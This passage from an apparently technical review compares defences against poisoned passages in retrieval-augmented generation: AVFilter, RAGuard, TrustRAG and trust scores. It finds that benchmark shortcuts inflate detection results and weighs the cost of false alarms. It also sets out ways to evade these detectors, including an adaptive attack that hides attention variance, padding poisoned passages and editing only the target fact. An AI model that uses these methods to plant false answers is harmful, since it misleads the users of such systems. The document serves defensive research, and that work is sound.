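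A later method uses attention weights, which show how much a model draws on each earlier token when it writes the next one. Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Stealth Lens*, reason that one false passage can override nine honest ones only if the model gives it unusual weight. They do not claim that attention measures cause and effect, only that it is a cheap and useful sign of influence. Their attention-variance filter, AVFilter, repeats these steps:

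1. Add up the attention that the answer's tokens give to each passage, averaged over the parts of the model that compute attention. Some versions count only the five or ten most attended tokens in a passage.
2. Express each passage's total as a percentage of the total for all retrieved passages.
3. If the variance of these percentages is above 26.2, remove the passage with the largest share. Otherwise stop.

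The filter also stops once it has removed a set fraction of the passages, usually one in ten. If ten passages had equal influence, each would receive 10% and the variance would be zero. If one passage received more and the other nine split the rest equally, the variance would reach the threshold when that passage's share was about 25%.

The filter can miss several poisoned passages that share the attention. If five received 14% each, they would hold 70% of the attention, but the variance would be only 16 and the filter would remove nothing. Choudhary and colleagues state that the method assumes a poisoned minority. It also needs at least two unpoisoned passages that support the correct answer, because a single one could attract enough attention for the filter to remove it.

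Most of their tests therefore used one poisoned passage among ten. The table gives success rates for PoisonedRAG when the passages came from Wikipedia and AVFilter counted every token. For GPT-4o, whose attention weights are not public, Choudhary and colleagues computed attention with Mistral-7B instead.

| Model and benchmark | No defence | RobustRAG keywords | AVFilter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, HotpotQA | 75% | 25% | 14% |
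| Mistral-7B, Natural Questions | 50% | 10% | 12% |
| Llama 2 7B, HotpotQA | 66% | 20% | 29% |
| Llama 2 7B, Natural Questions | 48% | 9% | 26% |
| GPT-4o, HotpotQA | 58% | 16% | 11% |
| GPT-4o, Natural Questions | 35% | 5% | 5% |

AVFilter greatly reduced the success of a lone poisoned passage, which a clustering filter usually cannot find. It did better than RobustRAG on HotpotQA with two of the three models, probably because it lets the model combine facts from several passages. With passages from Google Search, applying AVFilter and then RobustRAG reduced attack success to an average of 1.2%.

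CorruptRAG, an attack that calls the true answer outdated, was harder to stop in one case, with Llama 2 on RealtimeQA. It succeeded on 63% of questions without a defence, 39% when AVFilter counted every token, and 15% when AVFilter counted only the top five tokens. The best version of AVFilter varied between tests, so an operator would have to choose one without knowing which attack to expect.

The passages in these tests may have been unusually easy to spot. Kumar and Sahaym found that the PoisonedRAG-style passages contained the same text twice, and they were about twice as long as the unpoisoned ones. A longer passage can receive more attention because it has more tokens. Length cannot fully explain AVFilter's success, because the filter also worked against prompt injections of ordinary length and when it counted only the top five tokens.

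Choudhary and colleagues also built an adaptive attack. It starts from a PoisonedRAG passage and searches for replacement words that minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} + \lambda \, \mathrm{Var}(\text{attention shares}),$$

where the first term is small when the model gives the target answer and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second. This attack succeeded on 22% of questions on average and 35% at most. Each rate comes from only 20 questions, so 35% means seven successes. The search took up to five hours per question and required access to the model and the exact honest passages it would read. InceptionRAG needs only the system's responses to guide it, and it still got past AVFilter on most Natural Questions queries, as Zhang and colleagues found.

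Another group of methods is designed to trace an answer back to the text responsible. It includes RAGForensics, RAGOrigin and, since May 2026, Needle-in-RAG. Tracing can help an operator find and delete poisoned passages, but it does not protect a user who has already received the false answer. The test data can also make tracing look easier than it is. In the RAGOrigin data that Kumar and Sahaym examined, all 500 poisoned texts contained the target question and none of the 9,500 unpoisoned texts did.

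### Shortcuts in the benchmarks

*Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, October 2026) examines whether detectors succeed because the test passages share accidental features, mainly an exact copy of the question and an unusual length. Of the 21 published evaluations surveyed, eight used passages that verifiably contained the question, and five used passages with an unusual length or repeated text. Two used neither, and the published material for the other six was not detailed enough to tell.

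AUROC measures how well a detector ranks passages. It is the probability that the detector gives a random poisoned passage a higher score than a random honest one. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. In the tests of D-SCAN, another detector based on attention, the poisoned passages had 119 to 162 words and the honest ones exactly 100. Ranking the passages by word count alone gave an AUROC of 0.999.

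Kumar and Sahaym then ran their own tests on four collections of 21,000 to 34,000 documents, with 40 questions per collection and ten retrieved passages per question. For Natural Questions, they deleted only the copied question from the original PoisonedRAG passages. The retriever still returned 93% of the shortened passages.

| Detector | Poison missed, with question | Poison missed, without question | Honest passages flagged |
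|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 100% | 100% | 0.5%, 0.5% |
| RAGuard | 19.1% | 76.3% | 6.5%, 6.1% |
| TrustRAG clustering stage | 0% | 7.0% | 14.9%, 15.3% |
| RAGDefender | 4.5% | 17.2% | 2.5%, 11.7% |
| Check for the question only | 0% | 88.2% | 2.5%, 2.3% |

When the poisoned passages contained a copy of the question, a check that only looked for that copy found more of them than RAGuard did and flagged fewer clean passages. Without the copy, RAGuard missed three-quarters of the poisoned passages, and its AUROC fell from 0.953 to 0.758. This supports the explanation for its poor results against Divide and Doubt. The clustering filters' performance fell much less, because the five poisoned passages still resembled one another.

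A filter with a high detection rate can also leave the model with no passages. Kumar and Sahaym ran the TrustRAG developers' released filter on the five top-ranked passages, with the copied question included. All five were poisoned for 86 of the 100 questions, and the filter removed all five for 84 questions.

### A good ranking with a bad threshold

The medical collection provides the clearest example of a detector that ranks passages well but decides badly which ones to remove. The poisoned passages there were about 40 words long, and each was shorter than nearly all the honest documents. Kumar and Sahaym trained a neural network to estimate the probability that a passage was poisoned, using features that included its length. They removed passages with an estimated probability of at least 0.5. The network made no errors on the original poisoned passages.

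They then padded the poisoned passages to an ordinary length with words from honest documents in random order. The AUROC fell only from 1.000 to 0.953, but the network missed 98.6% of the poisoned passages. It had learned to treat short passages as poisoned, so padding moved almost all of their scores below the threshold of 0.5. Most of those scores were still higher than those of honest passages. With the threshold moved to flag 5% of honest passages, the network would have missed 32% of the poisoned ones.

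When Kumar and Sahaym retrained the network without the length feature, it missed only 2.6% of the passages padded with shuffled words. Another kind of classifier, trained on the full set of features, including length, missed none. The failure was therefore specific to their network, but someone who saw only the AUROC would not have noticed it.

Moving the threshold is harder in practice than in an experiment, because an operator can measure the scores of honest passages but cannot know how a new attack will score. Kumar and Sahaym tried a rule based only on the scores of honest passages. It reduced the network's miss rate on padded passages from 98% to 75% and flagged 1.5% more of the honest ones. When they also removed the copied question, the ranking was no better than chance, so no threshold would have helped. However, the retriever returned only 18% of those passages.

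The other detectors reacted differently to padding. These are the shares of poisoned medical passages they missed:

| Detector | Original | Padded with honest sentences | Padded with shuffled words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 6.2% | 36.1% | 0% |
| RAGuard | 0% | 51.9% | 0% |
| TrustRAG clustering stage | 0% | 78.1% | 82.7% |
| RAGDefender | 0% | 40.5% | 15.1% |
| Kumar and Sahaym's network | 0% | 98.5% | 98.6% |

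Perplexity and RAGuard easily caught passages padded with shuffled words, which read as nonsense, but missed much of the poison padded with honest sentences. RAGDefender also removed 60% of honest passages in the second column and 36% in the third, so its results are worse than they look. The clustering stage of TrustRAG failed against both kinds of padding, although mixing in harmless text had barely helped CamoDocs against the full TrustRAG system. One reason for the difference may be that harmless text made up about half of each CamoDocs passage but most of each padded medical one.

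These tests measured whether poisoned passages were retrieved and passed the filter, but not whether a model would still give the target answer after reading a false claim surrounded by so much other text. The poisoned medical passages also came from Kumar and Sahaym's own templates, and a perplexity filter detected them more easily than the text GPT-4 wrote for PoisonedRAG.

The most successful edits left almost nothing unusual to detect. Kumar and Sahaym changed only the fact in question in real passages and matched the usual length. Their network missed 95% of these passages on Natural Questions and all of them in the medical collection, and the retriever returned 86% and 96% respectively.

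A threshold can also reflect what errors cost. If missing a poisoned passage is $\rho$ times as costly as removing an honest one, the cheaper choice is to remove a passage when its probability of being poisoned is at least

$$\frac{1}{1+\rho}.$$

With $\rho = 10$, the threshold is about 9%. This rule works only if the estimated probabilities are accurate, and the network's were not accurate after padding. On the standard attacks, the network made the same decisions with this rule as with a threshold of 0.5 in 12 of 26 tests. In five of those tests the two thresholds were equal, and in the other seven the scores were too close to 0 or 1 for the choice to matter. Tests with such obvious clues cannot show whether an operator has chosen a good threshold.

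In all these experiments, the threshold failed because the poisoned passages changed, but a new set of questions can also cause problems. Choudhary and colleagues set AVFilter's threshold using RealtimeQA and Llama 2, at one standard deviation above the average variance for honest passages. With the same model and no poison, the filter removed a passage on 9% of multiple-choice RealtimeQA questions but on 36% of questions from Natural Questions.

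### False alarms when poison is rare

Most experiments attack every question, but nearly all questions to a real system would probably be free of poison. Suppose a system answers 10,000 questions a day from ten passages each, and an attacker has planted five passages for each of ten questions. If the retriever returns them all, 50 of the 100,000 retrieved passages are poisoned. Applying the rates that Kumar and Sahaym measured for RAGuard with the copied question gives these numbers:

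| | Poisoned | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved | 50 | 99,950 |
| Flagged | 40 | 6,497 |

Only about one flagged passage in 160 is poisoned. In general, if a share $\pi$ of passages is poisoned and the detector flags a share $t$ of those and a share $f$ of honest ones, the poisoned share of flagged passages is

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}.$$

In a laboratory test where half the passages are poisoned, about 93% of the passages the same detector flagged would be poisoned. In the 10,000-question example, it would have to flag no more than about 0.04% of honest passages for half of its flags to be correct. Confirming such a low rate takes thousands of honest passages. A detector that flags none of 200 honest passages could still have a true false-positive rate as high as 1.5%. Kumar and Sahaym set RAGuard's cut-offs using no more than 200 honest passages.

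The harm from false alarms depends on what happens to flagged passages. Reviewing 6,500 of them by hand each day to find 40 poisoned ones is impractical. Automatic removal is more practical, because a system can often lose one honest passage out of ten without changing its answer. But if the errors were independent, about half of all questions would lose at least one honest passage, and sometimes the removed passage would be the only one containing the answer.

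Papers also count false alarms in different ways. Choudhary and colleagues report that AVFilter removed a passage on an average of 24% of poison-free questions. Since it could remove only one of the ten passages retrieved for each question, it lost at most 2.4% of the honest passages. Jiao and colleagues report a false alarm rate of up to 10% for GuardRAG, but this is a share of passages, so it represents a greater loss of evidence than AVFilter's 24%.

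### Limits on sources

An operator can also restrict who may add passages, or give less weight to sources with a poor record. Kumar and Sahaym tried the second approach, using reviewers' decisions about a source's earlier documents to raise or lower its trust score, which changes the threshold for its new ones. In their data, however, knowing the source was always enough to tell whether a passage was poisoned, so they do not present the results as evidence of detection.

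Their simulations of the trust score are more informative. They depend on the share of passages that the operator expects to be poisoned:

| Expected share of poison | Confirmed poisoned documents before a well-trusted source becomes neutral | Wrong reviews that make an honest source less than neutral |
|---|---|---|
| 34.3% | 19 | 11.5% |
| 5% | 3 | 1.3% |

The stricter setting catches a dishonest source sooner but allows far fewer mistakes about honest ones, so reviewers would have to be right almost 99% of the time. An operator who replaced them with a detector that wrongly flagged 6.5% of honest passages would eventually distrust every honest source. With the looser setting, an attacker who had built up a good record could plant five passages for each of three questions before losing that record, even if reviewers caught every passage.

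Limiting the number of passages per source would be simpler. In the Macungie example, a limit of one would leave a single poisoned passage if the same account had posted all five, but would change nothing if the attacker had used five accounts. Wang and colleagues' multi-source system has such a limit but assumes that no attacker controls several sources. Kumar and Sahaym did not test an attacker with many accounts.

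The usual benchmarks are poorly suited to testing such limits. All the passages in Natural Questions and HotpotQA come from Wikipedia, so a limit of one passage per website would remove nearly all the genuine evidence. A limit per author would remove less of it, but a Wikipedia article may have many authors, and the benchmarks do not record who wrote each passage.
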